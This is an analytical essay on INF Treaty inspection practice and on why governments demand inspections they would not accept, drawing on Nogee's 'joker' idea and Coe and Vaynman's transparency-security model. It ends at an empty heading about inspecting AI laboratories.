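The On-Site Inspection Agency, a new part of the Defense Department, sent out the American teams and escorted the Soviet ones. In the first 60 days, inspectors from the two countries checked 7,681 items on the treaty's lists, including missiles, launchers and support equipment, according to Harahan. By May 1991 the Americans had carried out more than 400 inspections and the Soviets more than 230. The American inspections included the 114 baseline inspections of 1988 and 129 inspections of missile destruction. Most of the remaining 160 or so were presumably close-out and short-notice inspections, and the quota allowed no more than 60 short-notice inspections in three years.

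Each country destroyed its missiles in front of the other's inspectors:

| Country | Missile | Number destroyed | Last one destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | SS-20 | 654 | 12 May 1991 |
| | SS-12 | 718 | 25 July 1989 |
| | SS-23 | 239 | 27 October 1989 |
| | SS-4 | 149 | 22 May 1990 |
| | SS-5 | 6 | 16 August 1989 |
| | SSC-X-4 (cruise missile, never deployed) | 80 | First treaty year |
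| | Total | 1,846 | |
| United States | Ground-launched cruise missile | 443 | 1 May 1991 |
| | Pershing II | 234 | 6 May 1991 |
| | Pershing IA | 169 | 6 July 1989 |
| | Total | 846 | |

The Soviets disposed of 72 SS-20s by launching them, which American negotiators had at first opposed. American teams observed every launch.

The inspectors saw a great deal at the declared sites. The Soviets said at first that an SS-20 was too unstable to handle outside its canister, but they eventually took one out and separated its two stages, which the Americans weighed and measured with their own instruments. Roland Lajoie, the army general who directed the inspection agency, had earlier served as an attaché in Moscow. In August 1988 he watched several of his inspectors step inside a missile canister at the Kapustin Yar test range to get out of the rain. He recalled in *The INF Treaty* that four years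 earlier he would have been in serious trouble if the Soviets had found him within 100 miles of the range.

Most disagreements were small. At an air base in Arizona, Soviet inspectors asked why several cruise-missile canisters were 20 inches shorter than the one in the official photograph. Their American escort guessed that they suspected an undeclared model of the missile, but the inspectors made no accusation. The system encouraged this restraint, because teams could record facts and ambiguities but had no authority to decide whether the other side was complying. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, only the governments could make that judgment.

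### Votkinsk

The American compound at Votkinsk covered about two and a half acres and stood some 50 yards from the main exit of the missile plant. A railway line and a road ran past it. In the first weeks a duty officer and three inspectors watched the exit on each shift, day and night, and the team patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter. Inspectors worked in pairs, and Soviet escorts were present whenever the inspectors measured anything.

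The inspectors had to make sure that each missile leaving the plant was a legal SS-25 and not a banned SS-20. The plant shipped its missiles in canisters inside large railway cars. The best way to tell the two types apart was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on an SS-20 and 3.07 metres on an SS-25. The inspectors measured the car, then went inside and measured the canister, but neither measurement gave the length of the stage. Even when they used their right to have a canister opened, Lajoie said, it was difficult to see past the third stage.

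The treaty provided for an X-ray machine called CargoScan, and a cable would pull the whole railway car through it. The machine would also have exposed an SS-20 hidden inside a casing made to look like an SS-25. Lajoie admitted that hiding a missile this way was not the most likely way to cheat, because Votkinsk was the only place in the Soviet Union with 30 Americans permanently at the gate.

CargoScan caused the most serious dispute of the treaty's first three years. The Americans had it ready in January 1990, but Soviet officials objected over X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of the magnetic tapes. On 1 March they announced that a missile was leaving the plant. The American commander asked to scan it, the Soviets refused, and the car carrying it sat in a building in the American compound for eight days while the two governments argued. On 9 March the Soviets took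 it away and sent out two more missiles without letting the Americans scan them. The Americans did measure the cars by hand and had the first canister opened.

Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze. Experts from Washington and Moscow then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedures. The machine was working by the end of March. Until then, the Americans had monitored the plant for about 20 months without the equipment that the US government considered essential.

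The objection about the tapes probably had a serious purpose, because a tape would have given the Americans a lasting X-ray record of a modern intercontinental missile that the treaty did not ban. In 1987 the Pentagon had worried about its own unrelated weapons being exposed in a similar way.

### How the United States prepared Magna

At Magna, the American authorities had to protect unrelated work. The former Pershing works was part of a large Hercules complex that made rocket motors for several long-range missiles, including the MX and the Trident. Before the Soviets arrived, Hercules began building a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around the 185 acres they could monitor. The agency also gave the plant's employees security training.

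Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the fenced area each week. Soviet inspectors could watch all of them leave, but could stop and measure only those carrying cargo at least as large as the first stage of a Pershing II, initially 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. They used a tape measure and a fixed rod. They had the right to install their own X-ray machine but chose not to, so they learned the outside dimensions of a large rocket motor but little about its interior.

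The rules for visits to other declared sites also limited what inspectors could learn. According to Richter, they could look inside a building, vehicle or container only if it was large enough to hold a banned item. If part of a building was partitioned off or covered, the host had to show that no missile was there, but could do so by letting the team look in from the entrance. Hosts examined the inspectors' equipment at the airport. Inspectors could not take photographs themselves, so they asked the escort to take them, and each side kept a print.

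These methods worked well because the Americans knew where the inspectors were going. A Soviet delegation first visited Magna in February 1988, and the company and the agency then had more than four months to build the fence, plan the exits and brief the staff. The owner of a suspect site would have had only hours to prepare. Magna therefore shows that a host can shield unrelated work at a site it has time to prepare, which is weak evidence that the March proposal would have been safe.

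### Evidence of espionage and the cost of inspection

No public evidence shows that Soviet inspectors obtained an important American secret under the treaty, which is somewhat reassuring given how confidently officials had predicted espionage. But successful spying often stays secret for years, and the fullest account of the inspections, Harahan's book, is an official one. Harahan worked for the inspection agency, and the Defense Department and other agencies reviewed the book before publication and might have removed any mention of a known loss.

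The Americans also took precautions, so it is hard to tell whether the risk was small or well managed. The FBI chose the inspection agency's deputy director for counterintelligence. Customs officers searched the Soviet inspectors' baggage, and escorts accompanied them on inspections and to public events. Groups in Utah invited the inspectors to speak and to attend sports events, but the Americans did not allow them to visit private homes. Each government could also reject individuals on the other's list of inspectors, and in 1988 Washington barred eight Soviet nominees as spies.

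The Americans also learned from the inspections. Many of their team leaders were specialists on the Soviet Union, and some had been military attachés, whose job includes observing foreign forces. After the first round of visits, Lajoie said that the United States now knew more about Soviet forces. He also said that his inspectors at Votkinsk were "poking around a Soviet ICBM" (an intercontinental missile) to verify a treaty about shorter-range missiles. The best-documented case of inspectors gaining access to a weapon outside the treaty therefore involved a Soviet missile, which supports Richard Perle's view in March 1987 that the United States had more to gain from inspections.

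The available cost figures mostly cover the whole inspection effort. Officials estimated in early 1988 that inspecting and escorting would require up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. They used Air Force planes because leasing aircraft would have cost over $50 million a year. At Magna, the United States built a $1.6 million apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court for the Soviet inspectors, and the treaty required the Soviet Union to pay for it. None of these figures isolates the cost of preparing American sites, though Harahan says the military services of both countries spent considerable time and money preparing theirs.

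The United States had to prepare 31 sites for this treaty. Under the March proposal, it would have needed more resident monitors and a plan for unlisted places. The cost of protecting those places is impossible to estimate because the Soviets would have chosen them.

### The argument over undeclared SS-20s

The Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20s when it signed the treaty, and an update in June 1988 raised the figure to 654. American analysts had been unsure of the number throughout the negotiations. A New York City Tribune report of 4 February 1988, preserved in the same CIA papers as Nitze's speech, set out how far apart they were:

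| Source | Number of SS-20s |
|---|---|
| CIA and State Department, 1987 estimate | 550 to 600 |
| Soviet declaration, December 1987 | 650 |
| CIA and State Department, early 1988 | 700 |
| Draft national intelligence estimate, 1988 | 950 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 1,000 to 1,200 |

If the draft national estimate was correct, Moscow had kept about 300 missiles off its list, enough to carry 900 warheads. The Defense Intelligence Agency's figures implied 350 to 550 unlisted missiles.

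The newspaper reported that Carlucci, by then defence secretary, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff met the agency's director, Leonard Perroots, in late January. They reportedly pressed him to lower his figure, and he refused, saying that he had no new intelligence to justify a change. The newspaper's sources were unnamed, and its article gives two different days for the meeting, so its account of the pressure should be read with caution. There is stronger evidence for the disagreement over numbers. Jesse Helms, a Republican senator from North Carolina who led the opposition to the treaty, publicly used the agency's estimate to accuse Moscow of concealing between 165 and 300 missiles.

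The administration answered that the CIA had a lower estimate and that hidden missiles would be of little use anyway. Carlucci repeated Nitze's argument that the Soviets could not test them. Weinberger, who had left office, told senators that he did not know whether the extra missiles existed and that nobody had claimed verification was perfect. Carlucci defended the INF Treaty's lack of a right to visit any suspect missile site, but he agreed with critics that the next treaty, on long-range weapons, would have to give Americans that right.

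The Senate ended the political argument in May 1988, when it approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, before any inspection had taken place. The inspections that followed could not settle how many missiles the Soviets had. Teams confirmed that the declared missiles were where Moscow said they were and later watched the Soviets destroy all 654, but they would have seen the same thing if another 300 had been hidden at undeclared sites.

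The dispute is the strongest argument for the right Washington gave up, but that right would have been hard to use. The higher estimates came largely from assumptions about how many spare missiles the Soviets kept for each launcher, so an analyst could believe that several hundred missiles were missing with no idea where they were. American satellites, which would have had to guide the inspectors, were poor at finding mobile missiles that the Soviets wanted to hide.

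Later events make a large hidden force unlikely. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the independent governments of Belarus and Ukraine took over territory that had held many SS-20 bases. No secret stock of the missiles is publicly known to have been found there. The CIA and State Department estimate of 700 now looks much closer to the true number than the Pentagon's, although a small number of missiles could have been hidden in Russia and later scrapped. A right to visit suspect sites might have made Helms's accusation easier to answer in 1988, but there is no sign that it would have uncovered a violation.

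### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

The SS-23 was the Oka, the missile Gorbachev had agreed to include in the treaty over the objections of his generals. On 27 October 1989 an American team at Saryozek in Kazakhstan saw the Soviets destroy the last of the 239 they had declared. Early in 1990 the East German government acknowledged that its army had SS-23s, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria then acknowledged that they did too. The disclosures followed the collapse of communist rule in the region and did not result from any inspection.

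Moscow said that it had transferred the SS-23 missiles to its allies before signing the treaty, and that they were therefore no longer Soviet. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency considered the matter serious enough to send Congress a separate report on it in September 1991. The missiles were the same type that the Soviets had just finished destroying. According to Richter, the superpowers kept control of all nuclear warheads for their allies' missiles in peacetime, so an East German SS-23 could carry a nuclear warhead only if Moscow supplied one.

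American inspectors had already been close to these missiles in the summer of 1988, when they inspected the six missile bases that Soviet forces had declared in East Germany and the one in Czechoslovakia. They had no right to visit the bases of the East German or Czechoslovak armies, and they had no reason to go to Bulgaria, because Moscow had declared no sites there.

The suspect-site proposal of March 1987, as the Americans had worded it by June, would not have covered an SS-23 at an East German army base either. The proposal did not apply to shorter-range missiles such as the SS-23, and the base was East German property, outside the territory open to inspection.

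The Soviet counter-proposal on allied territory might have brought the Americans closer to finding the missiles, because a reciprocal right could have let them visit some East German and Czechoslovak army bases. They would still have needed to suspect that the missiles were there, and they probably could not have inspected bases in Bulgaria.

The gap arose because the treaty was bilateral and left out the missiles of both sides' allies. Richter reports that the United States insisted on a bilateral treaty, while the Soviet Union wanted a multilateral one that would oblige West Germany to scrap its Pershing IAs. NATO's critics knew about the Pershing IAs, so Moscow could press for their removal, and Kohl promised to destroy them. Western governments could not ask for a similar promise about SS-23s that they did not know about.

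Even if an American inspector had found one of these missiles, Washington would have struggled to prove a violation. Moscow could have replied that the missile belonged to an ally, as the Pershing IAs did. The allied governments got rid of their missiles by national decision, finishing in 2002, and neither superpower's inspectors verified the eliminations under the treaty.

### The Russian 9M729

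In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which American officials later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile could fly far enough to break the treaty. By then neither side could inspect even a declared site, because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, after 13 years.

For the 9M729 missile, an inspection right that lasted longer might have been more useful than one that covered more places. American officials said that Russia had tested the missile at Kapustin Yar, where American teams had watched the last SS-20s explode in 1991. But access alone would not have settled the dispute, which was about range, because nobody can establish a missile's range just by looking at it. When Russia displayed a launch canister for the 9M729 in January 2019, the United States declined to attend, arguing that a display could not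 show how far the missile flew.

The accusation relied on American intelligence about flight tests, so the case partly supports Nitze's claim that a country would find it hard to test a banned missile unnoticed. He had also assumed that the United States could respond in time. Washington spent years pressing Russia to give up the missile, failed, and left the treaty in August 2019.

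## Why governments demand inspections they would not accept

A government can gain by demanding inspections it would not accept, as long as it expects a refusal. Washington first proposed suspect-site inspection in March 1987. By August, the Soviets were much more likely to agree to some form of it, and American agencies were fighting to protect secrets that had been just as valuable in March.

### The arithmetic of a reciprocal demand

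Suppose a government demands a reciprocal right of inspection. If the other side accepts, the government gains a benefit B, mainly better information about cheating. It also pays a cost C, mainly the secrets that foreign inspectors learn on its own territory. Asking also earns some political credit, K, because the government looks serious about verification and can blame the other side for a refusal. If p is the probability of acceptance, the demand is worth

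K + p(B − C)

When p is close to zero, the demand is worth about K, however large C may be.

An agency that runs a listening station would also suffer most of the damage from an inspection there and get little of the credit for proposing it. But objecting uses up time and favours, and may make the agency seem to be obstructing the president. It has reason to object only when its expected loss from inspection, pC, is greater than what it would lose by objecting.

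The following numbers are invented. A broad demand brings the government a credit of 10. Its acceptance would bring a benefit of 40 and a loss of 100, and the loss would fall entirely on one agency. A fight inside the government would mean a loss of 5 for that agency. A narrow demand, limited to declared sites, brings a credit of only 2 because critics would call it weak, but its acceptance would bring a benefit of 25 and a loss of 5.

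| Chance of acceptance | Agency's expected loss from the broad demand | Does the agency object? | Value of the broad demand to the government | Value of the narrow demand to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | No | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| 8% | 8 | Yes | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 50 | Yes | −20 | 12 |

The chance that the broad demand will be accepted varies across these cases, while everyone's views of verification and secrecy stay the same. When that chance is 2%, the broad demand is clearly better for the government, and the agency does not object. The agency starts to object once the chance passes 5%, but the broad demand is still better for the government as a whole until the chance reaches 10%. At 50%, the broad demand is much worse than making no demand at all.

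The American reversal follows this pattern fairly closely, with one exception. West Germany objected before the proposal went to Geneva, when few people thought Moscow would accept it. Bonn probably risked little by objecting, because Washington had to consult it anyway about inspections on German soil.

The calculation also treats p as fixed, but a government can lower p by demanding more, and one that wants a refusal can keep adding conditions until the other side refuses.

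### The joker

Joseph Nogee, a political scientist at the University of Houston, described this tactic after 14 years of postwar disarmament talks. In *The diplomacy of disarmament*, Nogee (1960) argued that every plan from either side combined popular proposals with "at least one feature that the other side could not possibly accept". The other side had to reject the plan, and the proposer could then accuse it of opposing disarmament altogether. Nogee called the unacceptable feature the "joker" and developed the idea further with John Spanier in *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962).

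In the late 1940s, both sides' proposals contained a joker, a condition the other side could not accept. The Soviets demanded that the Americans give up their bombs before there was any workable system of control. The American Baruch Plan required the permanent members of the UN Security Council to give up their veto over punishing violators. Nogee points out that the earlier American plan on which Baruch drew did not include this condition. It was also unnecessary, since the Western powers could have acted against a violator under the UN Charter's right of collective self-defence. He also doubts that Congress would have gone along with the plan if the Soviets had accepted it.

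The joker also explains how two governments could seem to move closer for years without reaching agreement. Negotiators could drop one unacceptable condition once they had another. In June 1957, the Soviet Union agreed to international control posts on its own territory to police a nuclear test ban. This put the United States on the defensive, because Soviet resistance to inspection had been its best argument. Washington accepted the idea in principle but added the condition that both sides stop making nuclear material for weapons, under controls that Moscow was known to oppose. It officially dropped the condition early in 1959. In 1987, by contrast, Washington responded to Soviet concessions by removing a condition.

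Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament negotiator, described much the same practice. *Disarmament Prospects*, a 1961 student newspaper column by Collins, reports him as saying that diplomats on both sides learned to submit extremely complex proposals that they knew the other side would eventually reject. This gained them time to develop weapons at home and a refusal they could publicize abroad. The column is a second-hand account, and Stassen had lost a struggle over these negotiations, but he had taken part in them for years.

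A later paper on the Geneva nuclear and space talks, published by the Nautilus Institute (2012), found that each government was still making public proposals it knew the other could not accept. It also suggests that Western publics tolerated this because the talks let them believe that governments were pursuing arms control, and because without results nobody had to decide whether to trust the Soviets.

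Proving that a particular clause is a joker is hard. Nogee concedes that some may have been bargaining points and others left over from unresolved disputes inside a bureaucracy. He replies that they still served to prevent agreement, but this defines a joker by its effect, and a clause can have that effect without anyone intending it. Anywhere-anytime inspection was not a joker by that definition, because Washington withdrew it and got a treaty. The evidence on motives in March 1987 is mixed, so some officials may have intended it as a joker while others did not.

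### Transparency against security

The joker explains why a government might deliberately ask for too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that even sincere governments may be unable to find a level of inspection that both can accept.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a bargain between a state that might secretly build weapons and another that wants to stop it. Inspectors make cheating easier to catch, but they may also learn things that would help their own country in a war or an arms race. For a deal to work, inspection must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating (transparency), but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned (security).

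In slightly simplified notation, the transparency requirement is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here τ is the probability that monitoring catches secret arming in a given period, λ is the probability that the arming succeeds in that period, and k is the cost of arming. S is the value the two states save by avoiding conflict or an arms race, which the inspecting state can offer as a reward for compliance. W is what the cheating state can expect if its arming succeeds, and V is what it can expect if the other state catches and punishes it. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If weapons would come quickly or greatly change the military balance, the right side grows, and τ has to be higher to deter cheating.

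This sets a minimum level of monitoring. The security requirement sets a maximum, the most openness at which the inspecting state would still keep its side of the bargain. A deal that depends on inspectors is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspectors could learn only whether the other state was complying, there would be no maximum, and a deal would always be possible.

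The gap between the two limits depends on the weapon and the country. Inspectors need more access to find something small that a factory can make quickly or that looks like a civilian product. Inspectors also do more damage where the same buildings hold other secrets. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) address the related problem that almost all technology has both military and civilian uses, so states that want to limit military uses must avoid limiting civilian ones.

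Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to show how badly a government can misread a refusal. By 1996, Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes but kept obstructing inspectors. Inspectors had good reason to visit his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived in them, and the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons. A government that demands access can easily underestimate how much it would harm a host that has no banned weapons.

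Another example of a government protecting its weaknesses is Britain between the world wars. France feared German rearmament and wanted inspections as part of any limit on armies and air forces. The British Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. Britain resisted inspection from the start. Because France plainly wanted inspections, British officials had to consider the drawbacks of accepting them much earlier in the process than American officials did in 1987.

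Coe and Vaynman argue that the INF treaty became possible when negotiators designed inspections that revealed less, such as the scanning of missiles at Votkinsk. They are right about the final treaty, but they date the American shift too early. They place the anytime-anywhere proposal in the talks of 1980 to 1983 and say that American officials turned towards more limited inspections in 1986. Nine months before the signing, Washington was still asking for more than it could accept.

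Coe and Vaynman are also right that American policymakers concluded they could not accept their own proposal. But the conflict between transparency and security does not explain why those policymakers had made it. In the main version of the model, only one state can arm and only that state admits inspectors, so the state demanding access risks none of its own secrets. Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both states can arm and both admit inspectors. Each state then has a limit on how much inspection it can safely accept, and the lower limit restricts what either can demand. The Americans who drafted the March proposal had concentrated on the minimum inspection needed to verify Soviet compliance. While they thought the Soviets were likely to refuse, they had little reason to work out how much inspection the United States could accept.

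### Opening bids, learning and factions

There are three other possible explanations. The simplest is that negotiators ask for more than they expect to get so that they have room for concessions. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the underlying idea that both sides gain from an agreement, but each also wants the best possible terms for itself.

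A negotiator who deliberately asks for too much would normally try to trade the excess for something. There is no sign that Washington obtained a particular Soviet concession in return for reducing its demand in August. It decided on the change at home and then presented it in Geneva, where the Soviets had every reason to welcome it. Agencies would also have had less reason to be alarmed if they had known that the demand would be traded away, although negotiators do not always tell them. Deliberate overasking does not explain the veto clause in the Baruch Plan any better. Nogee accepts that the clause may have been a bargaining point, but the United States never offered to give it up.

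A second possibility is that officials propose inspections in good faith and discover the problems only when they work out the details, as Robert Linhard's warning about the cereal factory suggests. Individual officials may well have learned something this way in 1987, but the government had known about the general problem since 1951. Coe and Vaynman cite a CIA report from that year, which said that freer inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but also increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US", and recommended limiting inspections to protect American information. Baker and colleagues raised similar concerns in 1983.

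Learning explains the Soviet change better. Drawing on memoirs and Politburo records, Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet political leaders came to think their generals resisted inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The leaders concluded that inspections might embarrass the military but would have little effect on the balance of power, so they accepted more of them.

The third explanation is that factions within a government have different aims. An earlier American offer on long-range missiles included a ban that would have stopped the Midgetman, a small American missile that Congress had promoted and the Pentagon had never much wanted. Time's *Reagan Makes a New Offer* reports that the ban was seen as a concession to Caspar Weinberger and Richard Perle. A strange clause in an offer to Moscow may therefore be there to secure agreement among officials in Washington.

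Factions can also work against their own negotiator. Collins reports that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, made Stassen check even the smallest developments with Washington during the 1957 London talks. Stassen later accused Dulles of deliberately wrecking the conference.

Coe and Vaynman give factions less weight. In their view, domestic fights over arms control are bitter only because inspection threatens security. If it did not, a government could satisfy its sceptics by agreeing to whatever access they wanted. This claim is too strong for 1987, because some Defense Department officials also wanted to keep certain missiles, and more inspection would not have met that objection.

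Divisions among US officials and the low chance of Soviet acceptance together explain the demand for anywhere-anytime inspection well. In March 1987, officials who wanted strict verification and officials who wanted no treaty could both back it. They had to decide what they wanted only when the Soviets showed signs of agreeing.

### The Western reservation of 1955

The closest earlier parallel began on 10 May 1955, when the Soviet Union suddenly adopted several Western positions on general disarmament during talks in a UN subcommittee with the United States, Britain, France and Canada. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) lists the main concessions. Moscow accepted the Western ceilings on troop numbers, which were 1 to 1.5 million for the United States, the Soviet Union and China and 650,000 each for Britain and France. It also accepted the Western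 timing for nuclear disarmament and a single inspection body.

Jules Moch, the French delegate, said that "the whole thing looks too good to be true". The American delegate said he was gratified. Eight days later, the Western majority adjourned the subcommittee until after a July summit, over Soviet protests. At the summit, Western leaders did not mention the positions they had defended in the spring. Eisenhower instead proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other's aircraft photograph its territory. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) counts this among the failed attempts at great-power nuclear cooperation. On 6 September, Stassen announced a "reservation" on every position the United States had taken before the summit.

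The Soviet concessions had large gaps, so this may not simply be a case of a government embarrassed when the other side accepted its demands. The West wanted inspectors to have unrestricted access to whatever they needed to see, but Moscow offered access only to sites specified in the agreement. Moscow also admitted in its statement that a country could hide nuclear weapons from any inspectors, and said that states did not yet trust one another enough to open their industrial plants. Stassen's call for more research on inspection was a reasonable response to that problem.

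It was a less convincing reason to withdraw everything. Nogee records that in 1956 the United States categorically rejected the troop ceilings it had once favoured and proposed a ceiling of 2.5 million instead. Stassen explained that the West had suggested the lower figures under conditions the Soviets did not accept.

The Soviets had also changed their terms. In May they had demanded that all foreign bases be closed, which would have broken up NATO. Clemens and Griffiths report that they dropped this demand at the July summit but added a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 troops for smaller countries, when NATO was planning a West German army of 500,000. This closely fits Nogee's pattern of replacing one joker with another.

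In 1987, the United States dropped some of its inspection demands and went ahead with disarmament, whereas in 1955 it had suspended its disarmament offers and kept asking for more inspection. It could do this in 1987 because a total ban on one class of missile was still worth having without suspect-site visits. In 1955, nobody knew how to verify a ban on all nuclear weapons.

### The motives behind the zero option

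Reagan's original INF proposal, the zero option, raises similar suspicions. Perle was its leading advocate at the Pentagon. Alexander Haig, who was secretary of state when Reagan announced it in 1981, wrote in his memoirs that it was not negotiable, because the trade was so uneven. An adviser who opposed any treaty could have supported the proposal for that reason.

Some officials and allies were uneasy when Moscow began to agree. In May 1987, according to the National Security Archive, Reagan instructed the American negotiators to hold off on shorter-range missiles, on the grounds that Washington was still examining the Soviet proposal. NATO leaders then argued over whether to eliminate those missiles as well. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was the most doubtful.

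The United States, however, kept its offer. Reagan wanted the missiles eliminated, whatever his advisers had intended. He overruled Weinberger's attempt to save some of them, and at the signing he claimed credit for inventing the zero option six years earlier, as Gassert and colleagues recount.

The United States also stood to lose different things from the zero option and from suspect-site inspection. The zero option required it to give up several hundred missiles that it had deployed partly to trade away. Suspect-site inspection could have exposed intelligence and weapons programmes unconnected with the treaty, whose managers had never agreed to risk them. A president can more easily honour a demand that was once a bluff if he loses only what he was prepared to give up.

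### Chemical weapons inspection from 1984 to 1991

In April 1984, Vice President George Bush presented an American draft of a worldwide chemical weapons ban in Geneva. It allowed challenge inspections of government facilities at 24 hours' notice, with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union objected for more than three years and then accepted mandatory challenge inspection in August 1987.

The United States was slower to give up anywhere-anytime inspection in the chemical weapons talks than it had been to give up suspect-site inspection in the INF talks. It formally narrowed its position in July 1991, when it joined Australia, Britain and Japan in proposing weaker access rules. Their approach developed into "managed access", which lets inspectors in but allows the host to protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment, restricting routes or offering substitute evidence. The 1993 Chemical Weapons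 Convention combines managed access with challenge inspections that the host cannot refuse.

Negotiators lowered C in the calculation above while keeping much of B. An inspector may not be able to open every cabinet, but if a government keeps blocking the view and offers no other evidence, the inspecting countries have reason to be suspicious.

The chemical weapons negotiators had years to work on the problem, while the INF negotiators had less than four months between the August revision and the signing. Some governments used the time to test challenge inspections on themselves. Britain ran practice inspections at its own military sites to find out what a team would see and how the hosts could protect anything sensitive.

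Managed access, which limits what inspectors can see, may have given Washington an option in 1987 between unlimited access to undeclared sites and none. The September draft of the INF protocol already contained safeguards for sensitive information, so the idea was available. Such limits might not have satisfied the agencies that ran listening stations, but the United States could have covered a secret aircraft.

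### Soviet offers after the American retreat

Once Washington had shown that it disliked reciprocal access, Moscow could make generous offers at little risk. The National Security Archive notes that most of the proposals for still more intrusive inspection during 1987 came from the Soviet side, and it sees the American response as part of a series of missed opportunities. The new Soviet attitude may well have been sincere, but if Moscow expected Washington to refuse, it could promise almost any access without expecting to have to grant it.

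The talks on long-range weapons show why American refusals continued. Moscow wanted limits on sea-launched cruise missiles, and in September 1989 it offered to deal with them in a separate agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty*. A senior American official replied that such limits would be virtually impossible to verify. This was a serious technical objection, because the missiles are small and easy to hide. It also spared the United States from deciding how much of its navy to open to Soviet inspectors.

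An observer cannot tell from the American refusal whether the Soviets were bluffing. Only a test of access on Soviet territory could have shown that, and the Americans would have had to accept at least a trial of the inspections to get one.

### The joint nuclear tests of 1988

The two governments did hold such a trial for nuclear explosions. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it and argued that it could not measure Soviet explosions accurately enough from a distance. The Americans wanted to run a cable down a hole near the explosion and calculate the explosion's size from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. This would put American technicians at the Soviet test site. The Soviets preferred to rely on seismographs.

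Each side let the other measure one of its explosions. Soviet scientists came to the Nevada test site in August 1988, and American scientists went to the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, in September. They used both methods at both sites. The two governments signed new verification rules in 1990 and ratified the treaty later that year.

The United States had opened the kind of site that it wanted to enter. It had offered access as early as 1985, when Reagan invited Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada. That invitation exposed the United States to the drawbacks of being inspected, which the March 1987 proposal did only on paper. A sceptic could say that Reagan made the offer partly because Moscow had just announced a halt to its own tests and was winning favourable publicity.

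The Americans gave up little by hosting the experiment, though. Nevada was a known test site, the hosts chose the explosion and had months to prepare, and the visitors came to measure one quantity. The experiment shows that the Americans were sincere about this method of inspection, but they could still have objected to a surprise visit to a weapons laboratory.

A year later, the two governments applied the same idea to the treaty on long-range weapons. The Los Angeles Times reported in September 1989 that they were about to sign an agreement on "trial verification", which would let them test inspection methods before finishing the treaty. The Bush administration had proposed the idea in June, though Soviet officials insisted that their own experts in Moscow had devised the agreement. Such a trial makes agencies think about real inspectors earlier, while negotiators can still change the text.

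### How to recognize a sincere demand

A government that wants inspections may make the same speech and submit the same draft as one that hopes the other side will refuse them. The two are more likely to differ in how they prepare for acceptance. Preparation takes money and effort and is useful only if the other side agrees, so a government that expects a refusal has little reason to prepare.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a programme of surveys and protective measures costs 6 and would reduce the agency's loss from 100 to 30. If the chance of acceptance is 2%, the government would spend 6 to save an expected 1.4. The programme is worth its cost only if the chance is above about 9%.

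Trial inspections at home are probably the most informative way to prepare. When officials act as foreign inspectors at one of their own sites, they find out which secrets are visible, how long it takes to hide them and whether the rules work. Outsiders learn most from a trial if the government chooses a difficult site. Britain's practice challenge inspections addressed the problem of unrelated secrets more directly than the Nevada experiment, where the host controlled nearly everything.

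A government can also survey the sites that its own demand would expose. Baker and colleagues did part of such a survey in 1983, but they covered only the Pershing bases, which were the easy case. There is no public record of a comparable survey, made before March 1987, of the listening stations, laboratories and secret aircraft plants that caused the trouble in August. Such a survey could have been classified, so the lack of a public record is only weak evidence that none was made.

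Legislation is easier for outsiders to check. A legislature has to consider who may enter private property, on what grounds and with what compensation, and people whom the inspections would burden can object in public. In March 1987, the Reagan administration had not decided whether it needed a new law. Some governments can open their sites without a new law, so checking for legislation works best where the constitution protects private owners.

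Spending is also evidence of how serious a government is about inspection, since it has to pay for escorts, equipment, training and technical research. According to Collins, James Killian, who advised Eisenhower on science, complained that American research into methods of arms control had been half-hearted and that the researchers had assumed it would fail. This cast doubt on the government's public claim that it wanted inspection. The best-known cost estimates for the INF inspections date from after the treaty was signed.

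A government can consult the people who run the sites before demanding inspections. The United States consulted its European allies in March 1987, but probably not most of its manufacturers, since by November it had still not notified the companies whose plants the Soviets would inspect.

By these measures, the March proposal had some serious analysis and allied consultation behind it, but no settled legal basis and no draft rules for conducting a visit. This suggests the government was unprepared for the Soviets to accept, which is a weaker charge than bad faith. Even a sincere government may prepare little for inspections it expects the other side to refuse. Poor preparation is therefore better evidence about whether a government can carry out its offer than about why it made the offer.

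Consulting the owners of sensitive sites can produce unreliable answers, as the allies' renewed objections in August 1987 showed. Owners can judge as well as anyone whether the other side will accept a proposal, and they risk little by agreeing to it while acceptance seems unlikely. An owner's answer is more reliable if the owner has let in a trial inspection team or told a legislature what protection the site would need.

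## What inspectors at an AI laboratory would need to see and could take away

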